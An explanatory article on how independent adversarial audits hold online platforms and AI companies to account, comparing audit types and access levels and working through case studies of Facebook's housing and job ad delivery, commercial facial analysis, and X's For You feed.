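# What independent adversarial audits can and cannot do to hold online platforms and AI companies to account

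## What an adversarial audit is and how it differs from company and government checks

An audit of an online platform or AI system is a structured check of the system, or of the company that runs it, against a stated expectation, such as a law, a technical standard or a claim the company has made. These systems now rank what people read, choose which advertisements they see, screen job applicants and answer medical and legal questions, but the companies that run them publish little about how they work. In an adversarial audit, outsiders test the system without needing the company's consent. They choose the question themselves and usually see only what a user or customer could see. These outsiders are academics, journalists, campaign groups and sometimes ordinary users.

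Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, traces adversarial auditing to the 1960s in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). Social scientists were then beginning to check whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. Metaxa contrasts this approach with a financial audit, in which the company has to hand over its data. AI auditors typically don't get that cooperation, so they have to infer what the system is doing from its outputs.

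### What counts as an audit

*Auditing AI* (2026), an open-access book by Metaxa and other scholars in the Marquand House Collective, defines an AI audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) sets a narrower test. The assessor must work separately from the team that built the system and measure a named target against a stated expectation, in order to hold someone to account.

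On that definition, a company can audit itself as long as the people checking are separate from the engineers. A product team's review of its own work does not qualify. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call such a review "evaluation" or "assurance".

### Five kinds of check

Four arrangements besides adversarial audits are common. In a company-run audit, a company uses its own staff to check its system, as Facebook does with its in-house tool Fairness Flow. In a commissioned audit, the company selects and pays an outside firm to do the checking. Some companies commission audits by choice, and others are required to, as the largest platforms are every year under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

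A regulator-run audit is an examination by a public authority that can use legal powers to obtain evidence. For example, Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels paying higher commissions. *Auditing algorithms*, a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the joint body of four UK regulators, cites the case.

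An invited evaluator is an outside organisation that examines a system on terms agreed with the company. A government body counts as an invited evaluator when it comes by agreement and uses no legal powers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 under such an agreement. Embedded evaluators are invited evaluators whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems.

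| | Adversarial audit | Company-run audit | Commissioned audit | Regulator-run audit | Invited evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question | The auditor | The company | The company, or the law behind the audit | The authority, within its remit | Both sides, by agreement |
| Who pays | The auditor or its funders | The company | The company | The authority | Depends on the agreement |
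| What the checker can see | Outputs, public records, published code, users' donated data | Potentially everything | Internal systems, staff and data within the contract or law | Public material, plus whatever its legal powers reach | Anything from outputs alone to model internals |
| What the checker can compel | Nothing | Only what management allows | What the contract or law obliges the company to supply | Evidence covered by its legal powers | Nothing beyond the agreement |
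| Who controls publication | The auditor | The company | Usually the company, subject to any legal duty to publish | The authority, within confidentiality rules | Depends on the agreement; the company may hold a redaction right |
| Who can impose a penalty | Not the auditor; a regulator or court may act on the findings | Nobody outside the company | Not the auditor; a regulator may act on the report | The authority, or a court | Not the evaluator |

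(A redaction right is a company's contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication.)

Adversarial auditors have the most freedom to choose what they investigate and what they report, but the least control over their access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with significant access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access.

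Each position on that spectrum has its own weakness. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that commercial deadlines can push a company's safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They add that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Commissioned auditors want to keep their clients, so they may cater to the companies that pay them, a problem that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics call "audit capture" in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*. Adversarial auditors have no client to please, but Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods once the results are out.

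In principle, regulators look best placed to audit platforms because they can use every technique that outsiders use, as well as interviews and internal documents. But according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), they need explicit legal powers to use these methods and the money to hire people who can.

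### Conflicting labels

Writers apply "independent", "external" and "third-party" to almost any of these arrangements except the company's own check. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, uses "adversarial" and "third-party" interchangeably for audits in which outsiders examine a system without its developer's cooperation. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* calls an audit "internal" when independent outsiders work with the developer. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European groups that audit platforms, also call their own work "adversarial", and distinguish adversarial audits from others by whether the auditor has a contract with the company.

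Birhane and colleagues make the same distinction, but they call any auditor with a contract "internal", including those whom the EU's Digital Services Act calls "independent". Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for auditors with deep access to a company's secrets, an arrangement that Eticas would class as second-party. The standards body ISO, in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), defines second-party auditors as customers and others with an interest in the organisation, while its third-party auditors include certification bodies and government agencies. A users' group that tests a social network could arguably count as a second party under these definitions.

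When a company advertises an independent audit, the auditor may be a firm that the company chose and paid. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits can hide a system's problems and give cover to badly designed AI. Who chose the question, who paid and who could edit the report are better signs of an audit's independence than the label "independent".

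### How outsiders gather evidence

Most audits of platforms infer how the platform works from what it displays. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the vast majority of empirical studies of recommendation algorithms rely on the algorithm's outputs, without access to its internals. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes the usual steps. The auditors choose a question and write scenarios, each with a type of user and a series of actions. Bots or people act out the scenarios, and the auditors record and analyse what the platform returns.

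Other audit methods work from a system's outputs, but in a code review auditors read the source code, or a plain-language description of it, to learn what the designers set the system to maximise. This method is limited because few companies publish their code, the codebases are huge, and some harms appear only once people use the system.

In scraping, a person or a program sends repeated queries to a site, or scrolls through its pages, and saves the results. The method suits descriptive questions, such as what share of search results contain a given term, but a small change to the site's layout can break a scraping program.

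Auditors run sock-puppet accounts, which imitate different types of users, to record what a platform shows each type. The Wall Street Journal ran 100 such bots on TikTok in 2021. These accounts only approximate real people, and a platform that detects them may show them unrepresentative content. Newer work, such as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), replaces fixed scripts with AI agents that reason about each item before acting.

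In data donation, real users give auditors a record of what a platform showed them, either as a download or through a browser extension. Diakopoulos considers this evidence better than evidence from simulated users because it captures what people experienced. Recruitment is difficult because volunteers seldom make up a representative sample.

Paired tests compare two cases that match in all respects but one, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the responses differ consistently, the altered detail is the likely reason. These tests are much easier to run on an AI system than on a firm's human recruiters, because an auditor can easily query the system over and over (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

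### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the system's internals. In a neural network, these include the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the activations, which are the values the network computes for a given input.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add two categories. Grey-box access is a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities a language model gave to the words it might have produced. Outside-the-box access covers material around the system, such as documentation, training data and the company's own test results. The boundaries between categories are not settled, since Casper and colleagues put source code outside the box, while Cen and Alur count it as white-box.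 Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem, at least for models, with a numbered scale that starts with the final output, moves to the raw scores behind it, and then adds access to the network's hidden layers one at a time, working inward.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system being examined. Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and one who sees only outputs cannot separate the effects of the model from those of the filters around it. Both positions can be right, because the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Metaxa's group needed only chatbots' answers to find that they described US abortion law correctly about 78 per cent of the time. An auditor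 who wants to know whether further training would remove a chatbot's safeguards can learn much more with access to the model's weights.

An auditor's access tends to depend on its relationship with the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) pairs internal teams with white-box access, trusted third parties with grey-box, regulators with either, and outside researchers with black-box. Charnock and colleagues report that even when companies invite external evaluators, they often restrict them to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. Outsiders who study a personalised feed are even worse off, because its inputs include each user's history and the behaviour of millions of other people, most of which an outsider can neither set nor observe.

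### From a finding to a correction

Diakopoulos stressed in November 2026 that audits do not guarantee accountability, because other people have to understand the information they produce and act on it. For an audit to lead to accountability, someone must detect a harm, attribute it to the system and judge it against a standard. Then someone with power must take the matter up, and the company must correct the system, willingly or under orders.

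In an early case, rival airlines noticed their flights missing from SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, and compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias".

Detection is the link that an adversarial audit seems most able to supply alone, because outsiders can look for harms that a company has overlooked or would rather not find. Even so, Eticas says that adversarial audits identify instances of bias and help regulators and the public ask the right questions, but do not aim to assess a whole system conclusively.

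Finding the cause of a pattern is harder. If women see fewer advertisements for a certain job, the cause might be the platform's software, the advertiser's settings or the users' own clicking. Auditors cannot tell which from donated data alone. Randomised experiments run by the platform give the strongest evidence of cause, but they are rare and happen only when the platform chooses. In the SABRE case, the airline's president settled the question by saying, in effect, that bias in the airline's favour was the reason for building the system, but few auditors can count on such an admission.

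Even with sound measurements, an auditor needs a standard to judge them against. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, because its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same data. An adversarial auditor can choose a standard and defend it, but has no authority to make the company accept it.

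The last two links depend on other people because an outside auditor cannot order a company to do anything. People the DRCF consulted said that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no means of redress. Birhane and colleagues looked at 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and that results such as a product recall, a redesign or a policy change were "fairly uncommon".

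## Housing and job advertisements on Facebook: from an outside finding to a government settlement

Facebook's housing advertisements are a rare case in which outside audits preceded a legally binding change to a platform's algorithm. Starting in 2016, journalists and academics bought advertisements on Facebook to learn which people advertisers could exclude and which people the advertisements reached. In 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, and settled the same day. The settlement required Meta to change how it distributes housing advertisements in the United States, under court supervision.

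ProPublica made the first of these purchases in 2016, when its reporters placed housing advertisements that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", although US law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit. Facebook then banned some of these options for housing advertisements, but *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) points out that advertisers could get the same result by other means. In 2019 Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code.

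ProPublica's claim was about what the tool allowed, so one accepted advertisement was enough to prove it. But that advertisement could not show what happens when an advertiser excludes nobody. The advertiser chooses an audience (targeting), and Facebook then picks which members of that audience see the advertisement (delivery).

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019, and the charge covered both steps. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Within a week, Ali and colleagues published experiments on that question. Their study is very unlikely to have prompted the charge, but it provided public evidence on the point Facebook disputed.

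### How a paired-advertisement test works

Each time Facebook has space to show a user an advertisement, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. It multiplies each bid by the "estimated action rate", its prediction of how likely the user is to click or otherwise respond, then adds a score for the advertisement's quality, and the highest total wins. If the system predicts that men will click on an advertisement more than women, men will tend to see it more, even if the advertiser wanted to reach both.

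Budgets also affect who sees an advertisement. Ali and colleagues ran identical advertisements with daily limits from $1 to $50. The cheapest reached audiences that were over 55 per cent male and the most expensive reached audiences under 45 per cent male, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of an advertisement's content therefore has to hold everything else constant:

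1. The auditor builds one audience, often by uploading a list of people, and doesn't target by gender or race.
2. The auditor writes two advertisements that differ only in content, meaning the text, the image and the page they link to.
3. Both get the same budget, bidding strategy and objective, such as winning as many clicks as possible.
4. Both start at the same time, so that they face the same rival advertisers and the same people online.
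5. The auditor compares the share of men, or of white users, among the people who saw each one.

The audience does not have to be exactly half male, because any imbalance affects both advertisements equally. If content played no part in delivery, men should make up the same share of the people shown each advertisement.

Facebook gives every advertiser a breakdown of viewers by gender, based on what users have entered in their profiles, but none by race. Ali and colleagues therefore inferred race from location. North Carolina publishes voter records that include each voter's name, address and race. The researchers split the state's largest media regions into two groups and uploaded lists of 400,000 white voters from the first group, which included Raleigh–Durham, and 400,000 Black voters from the second, which included Charlotte. Facebook reports the region where people see an advertisement,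 so the researchers counted a viewer in Charlotte as Black and a viewer in Raleigh as white.

They also built a second audience with the races swapped between the regions, so that they would not mistake a local preference, such as strong demand for luxury flats in Charlotte, for a racial difference. About 10 per cent of deliveries took place outside the chosen regions, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not assign those viewers a race.

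### What the delivery experiments found

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. They advertised 11 kinds of job, using five images for each, and targeted the same audience every time. The lumber job advertisements reached people who were over 90 per cent male and over 70 per cent white. Those for janitors reached people who were over 65 per cent female and over 75 per cent Black. The audiences for housing advertisements differed little by gender, but the Black share ranged from about 51 per cent to over 72 per cent, depending on the property.

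The researchers then looked for the source of the skew. In tests with advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics, the image affected the skew far more than the text did. When they swapped the two images partway through a run, the male and female shares of the audience reversed within an hour, although men and women had not noticeably changed how often they clicked.

Next, they made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image data. They aimed the ads at all US users, and the invisible masculine pictures still reached a markedly higher share of men than the invisible feminine ones. Viewers could not have caused that difference by reacting to the pictures. Facebook's software most likely classified the images automatically and used the result to select who saw the ads.

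This is unusually strong evidence about a mechanism, given that the researchers had only black-box access. However, they wrote the advertisements themselves, and they caution that their results do not describe all advertisements for lumberjack jobs or flats. They also distinguish skew from discrimination, since showing cosmetics advertisements mostly to women may reinforce a stereotype but is unlikely to break the law.

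### Separating skew from qualifications

A platform could defend the lumberjack result by arguing that more men than women are qualified for the job and that its system merely showed the ad to qualified people. US employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, addressed this defence with a test that paired jobs that need similar qualifications but whose current workforces differ by gender.

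One pair of advertisements was for pizza delivery drivers at Domino's and grocery delivery drivers at Instacart. The two jobs require the same qualifications, but 98 per cent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. (The Domino's figure came from a British pay-gap report, although the advertisements ran in North Carolina.) If a platform shows the Instacart advertisement to relatively more women, qualifications cannot explain the difference. The system has probably learned who holds such jobs now, or who tends to click on advertisements for them. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

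Imana and colleagues ran each pair on three audiences. On Facebook, all nine tests showed a statistically significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant skew, and the other showed a slight skew in the opposite direction.

LinkedIn's result is weaker evidence against gender skew than it looks. LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the gender of viewers, so the researchers inferred it from counties, and LinkedIn withheld the county for roughly a third or more of the impressions. (An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user.) In one run, women accounted for 49 per cent of the remaining impressions for Domino's and 54 per cent for Instacart. The gap is in the expected direction, but with fewer than 500 usable impressions per advertisement it could easily be chance. The tests do show that LinkedIn had far less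 skew than Facebook for these jobs, which suggests that online advertising need not produce such large gaps.

The researchers also checked whether Facebook could attribute the skew to advertisers' choices. They had first asked it to find people likely to apply, which one could argue was a request for the skew. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three tests for each kind of job still showed a significant skew.

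### What a large gap proves

An invented example shows how strong this sort of evidence can be. Suppose an auditor runs two advertisements with 10,000 impressions each. Men receive 65 per cent of the impressions for the first and 45 per cent for the second, a gap of 20 percentage points. If every impression is independent of the others, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

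√(0.65 × 0.35 / 10,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points

The gap is therefore about 29 standard errors wide (0.20 ÷ 0.0069). Researchers usually treat a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors as statistically significant, so chance is not a credible explanation.

But the impressions aren't fully independent. The same person may see an advertisement several times, and each repeat adds little new information. If everyone saw it four times, the 10,000 impressions would represent only 2,500 people, and the gap would fall to about 14.5 standard errors. Early clicks can also affect later delivery, so if a few men click in the first hour, the platform might show the advertisement to more men for the rest of the run. Only the platform knows who saw each advertisement and, as Imana and colleagues acknowledge, only it can verify independence. Auditors can reduce the problem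 by counting people instead of impressions, as Ali and colleagues did, and by repeating the test with new audiences.

In this example, the dependence between impressions would have to be extreme to matter. The gap would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance if 10,000 impressions carried as little information as 46 independent ones. With smaller gaps or samples, dependence could change the conclusion.

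The two percentages prove a disparity but not its cause. Rival advertisers might have bid more for women during one of the runs. A paired design rules that out, leaving the platform's response to the ads' content as the explanation. Even then, the auditor can't tell whether the system used gender itself, used interests that correlate with gender, or correctly predicted who would click.

The numbers are even weaker evidence of intent. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur list developers' intentions among the blind spots of black-box audits. This matters in court because US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, while disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. Delivery experiments provide more direct evidence of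 disparate impact than of disparate treatment.

The research also took years. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann trace it from a 2013 study that found racial bias in Google's advertisements, through the 2019 experiments that attributed skew to Facebook's algorithm, to their own 2021 test of whether qualifications could explain the skew.

### What the Justice Department obtained

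After HUD's charge, Facebook chose to have the case heard in federal court, and HUD referred it to the Justice Department, which alleged both kinds of discrimination. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the complaint covered the targeting options, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the delivery algorithms. It alleged that those algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Outside researchers had no way to check which inputs the algorithms used, and because the parties settled, no trial tested the claim.

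Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum and a trivial sum for a company of its size. The other terms, which mattered much more, required Meta to drop the look-alike tool for housing advertisements and build a system to reduce the disparities in delivery. If the department had found the new system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the lawsuit would have resumed.

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. For each group, it compares the group's share of an advertisement's impressions with its share of all the impressions that people in the target audience received from any advertiser over the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences between these shares. For example, if men and women each received 50 per cent of all impressions, but men received 40 per cent of the advertisement's impressions and women 60 per cent, the differences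 add up to 20 percentage points and the variance is 10 per cent. This means that 10 per cent of the advertisement's impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

The system measures this repeatedly while an advertisement runs, and raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the shares closer together. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The settlement set targets for the percentage of housing advertisements that had to stay within a given variance:

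| Size of advertisement | Gender variance of 10% or less | Gender variance of 5% or less | Estimated-race variance of 10% or less | Estimated-race variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more impressions | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 or more impressions | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

The parties also appointed the consulting firm Guidehouse as reviewer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to give Guidehouse any information it needed to verify compliance, and the court could settle disputes over what that included. Court oversight was to last through 27 June 2026.

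No researcher could have obtained any of this. The 2019 and 2021 teams saw results only for advertisements they had paid for, while Guidehouse receives figures on every housing advertisement with at least 300 impressions.

In practice, the reviewer has less access than the agreement suggests. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that every four months Meta sends Guidehouse aggregate impression counts and its own variance calculations. The firm redoes the calculations and compares the results with the targets. It runs no test advertisements and has no privileged access to Meta's internal data, so it has little way to tell if the counts are wrong. This is a commissioned audit, since Meta proposed the firm and pays it, but the department had to consent to the choice.

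The U.S. Department of Justice's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists five Guidehouse reports from June 2023 to October 2024. In at least the first two, Guidehouse found that Meta had met its targets.

### Testing the repair from outside

Imana and colleagues also tested the new system by running the same advertisement with and without it. Meta applies the system to anything an advertiser labels as housing, so they made two copies of advertisements for other things, such as golf, hair products and university courses, and labelled one copy of each as housing. They ran 36 such pairs, half to measure delivery by gender and half to measure delivery by race.

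The system's effect was clearest for race. Without the system, all 18 advertisements exceeded 10 per cent variance. With it, all 18 fell below 10 per cent, and 15 fell below 5 per cent. The evidence is slightly circular, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average delivery of the adjusted advertisements. Strictly, they showed that the system pulls different advertisements towards a similar racial mix, as it should if it works.

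However, the adjusted advertisements on average reached 9.8 per cent fewer people, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six tests with a hair-product advertisement, both of the groups being compared saw it less often. Lawyers call this "levelling down", where the gap narrows because the better-served group loses rather than because the other group gains. The researchers got better results by dividing the budget equally among demographic groups and running a separate campaign for each, so the higher cost came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of fairness.

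The settlement's wording has other weaknesses. It counts impressions instead of people, so an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every advertisement the same weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could meet the 81 per cent target while exempting the largest 19 per cent of advertisements, which accounted for 79 per cent of all impressions. They do not claim that Meta has used this loophole, but Guidehouse's routine check of the overall percentages would not reveal it.

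In 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, Black users made up 43 to 44 per cent of its audience. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent they saw with no adjustment. The test was small, with one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less where no legal target applied.

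*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system covers only race and gender, so it does not protect against discrimination based on disability or national origin. The Justice Department's complaint had included both.

### Meta's position and the lawsuit over college advertisements

Meta's account of its own role has changed. In earlier litigation it argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". By January 2023 it accepted that delivery could differ between groups even when the advertiser did no targeting. Meta (2023) attributed this to factors such as people's interests and activity on its services, and stressed that its policies already prohibited advertisers from discriminating. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, presented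 the new system as part of the company's longstanding work against discrimination and wrote that approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving but that Meta could not wait for consensus.

In court, Meta still denies that it is liable for how it delivers advertisements. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued it in Washington, DC, over college advertisements, which the settlement does not cover. The group alleges that Meta steers for-profit colleges' advertisements towards Black users and public colleges' advertisements towards white users. Brookings links the case to a 2024 audit by Princeton researchers that reported this pattern.

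Meta argued that the complaint stated no valid claim and that the company was immune under Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected both arguments in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Meta had discriminated. If the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs may be able to demand internal documents, which paired tests cannot provide.

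### Facial analysis: when publicity was enough

In at least one field, companies fixed much of the problem without a lawsuit. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems almost never misclassified lighter-skinned men but were wrong about darker-skinned women between 21 and 35 per cent of the time.

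Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported a second test with the same photographs, carried out about six months after the first results came out. They added Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
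| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved sharply, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates close to those the named companies had in the first audit. This is good evidence that publicity changes the companies it names and has much less effect on their competitors. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used and may have improved more on those than on faces in general.

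Amazon disputed the findings. Matt Wood, a senior manager in its cloud business, objected that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, rather than facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. Wood also said they had used an outdated version of the product and ignored Amazon's advice that police should accept only matches with at least 99 per cent confidence. Wood added that Amazon's own tests had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

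Buolamwini replied that Amazon was also selling the gender feature, and that bias in one system for analysing faces was a reason to check the others. Dozens of AI researchers later backed the audit in an open letter and called on Amazon to stop selling the technology to police. The objection about recognition was partly fair, since the audit measured errors in guessing gender, not in identifying suspects. But it didn't answer the finding about the product the auditors had tested.

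Money probably explains much of the difference between the two cases. A facial analysis company that reduces its errors has a better product to sell, and anyone with the photographs can check the improvement. Facebook's skew came from a system that predicts who will click, which is central to how it sells advertising, and correcting the skew made advertisements more expensive.

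## How X ranks posts: testing the outputs and reading the published code

The auditors of Facebook's advertisements could run two advertisements that differed in one detail and compare who saw them. Auditors of X, formerly Twitter, cannot isolate a cause so easily, because a personalised feed depends on each user's history. But X has published much of the code behind its feed, which few platforms do. Outsiders can therefore investigate what the system favours both by recording what it shows to different accounts and by reading the code.

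X has two main feeds. Following shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. For You, the default, adds posts from other accounts and uses an algorithm to choose and order them. Researchers often treat Following as the baseline and measure how For You differs from it.

### How For You scores a post

When someone opens For You, X gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026) describe in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each one, among other reactions. The system then combines the predictions into a score:

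score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X chooses the weights, which set how much each kind of reaction counts. After scoring, the system adjusts some scores, filters out certain posts and mixes in advertisements.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5. An invented example shows how much such a change can matter if the other weights stay the same:

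| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 30% | 5% | 1% | 0.335 | 0.250 |
| Post B | 10% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.408 | 0.195 |

Post B ranks first under the old reply weight and post A ranks first under the new one, although the code and the predictions are the same. An auditor who has the code but not the weights cannot tell which post ranks first.

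### Testing the feed with artificial accounts

Before researchers can test a feed with sock-puppet accounts, they have to train each account to show its assigned identity, for example by following certain people or watching certain videos, and they should then check that the training worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to appear left-leaning or right-leaning, then classified about 60 recommended videos per account to check whether TikTok's recommendations matched the intended politics. The researchers collected those videos without playing them, because playing them could have trained the accounts further.

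This control lets researchers change one attribute of an account and see how the feed changes. They learn how the platform treats accounts that behave in a given way, but not how many real people behave that way.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* reports on 1,120 accounts that researchers ran on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey-based classification of American voters, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose, in character, whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account had four ten-minute sessions a day on each feed, and together the accounts saw more than 200,000 posts.

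| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

The percentages in the third column sound larger than the change a user would notice. Per hundred posts, For You showed about 1.5 more toxic posts and 3.5 more right-leaning posts than Following did.

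The averages also combine very different results for left- and right-leaning accounts. For You showed left-leaning accounts 80 per cent more toxic content than Following did, but made no significant difference for right-leaning accounts. Both groups saw over a fifth more right-leaning content in For You, and right-leaning accounts saw 17 per cent less left-leaning content. Personalisation towards each user's own politics cannot explain the whole pattern, because left-leaning accounts also saw more right-leaning content.

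Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location had no consistent effect on average. Among individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The researchers treat those results as exploratory because each is based on groups of only 20 accounts.

Results from artificial accounts may not apply to real users. GPT-4o may react to posts differently from the people it imitates, and its instructions pushed it to engage with at least one in every five posts. All the accounts were new, so X had little data about them, and the test ran in the weeks around a presidential election, which are unusually political.

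The Following feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the accounts chose whom to follow from X's own list of suggestions. The feed therefore already reflected one of X's recommendation systems, and comparing the two feeds would not reveal any lean to one side in those suggestions.

A separate audit also found a rightward tilt. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, cited in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), ran 120 sock-puppet accounts during the same election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from recommendations to people who did not follow them.

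### Testing the feed with real users

Data donation avoids the problem of imitating users because volunteers share data from their own accounts. Researchers who study X now rely on volunteers because X no longer lets their software request data, according to the recruitment text in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025).

Volunteers can be hard to keep. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, 17,095 people installed a browser extension but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Those who stay may differ from those who leave, and an extension on a desktop computer doesn't record what people see on their phones.

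Even a perfectly representative panel would not show whether a feed is full of angry posts because of the algorithm or because of the user's past clicks. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025), a paper from the German research institute WIK, warns that donated data rarely supports causal claims about user attributes because so many other differences between users go unobserved.

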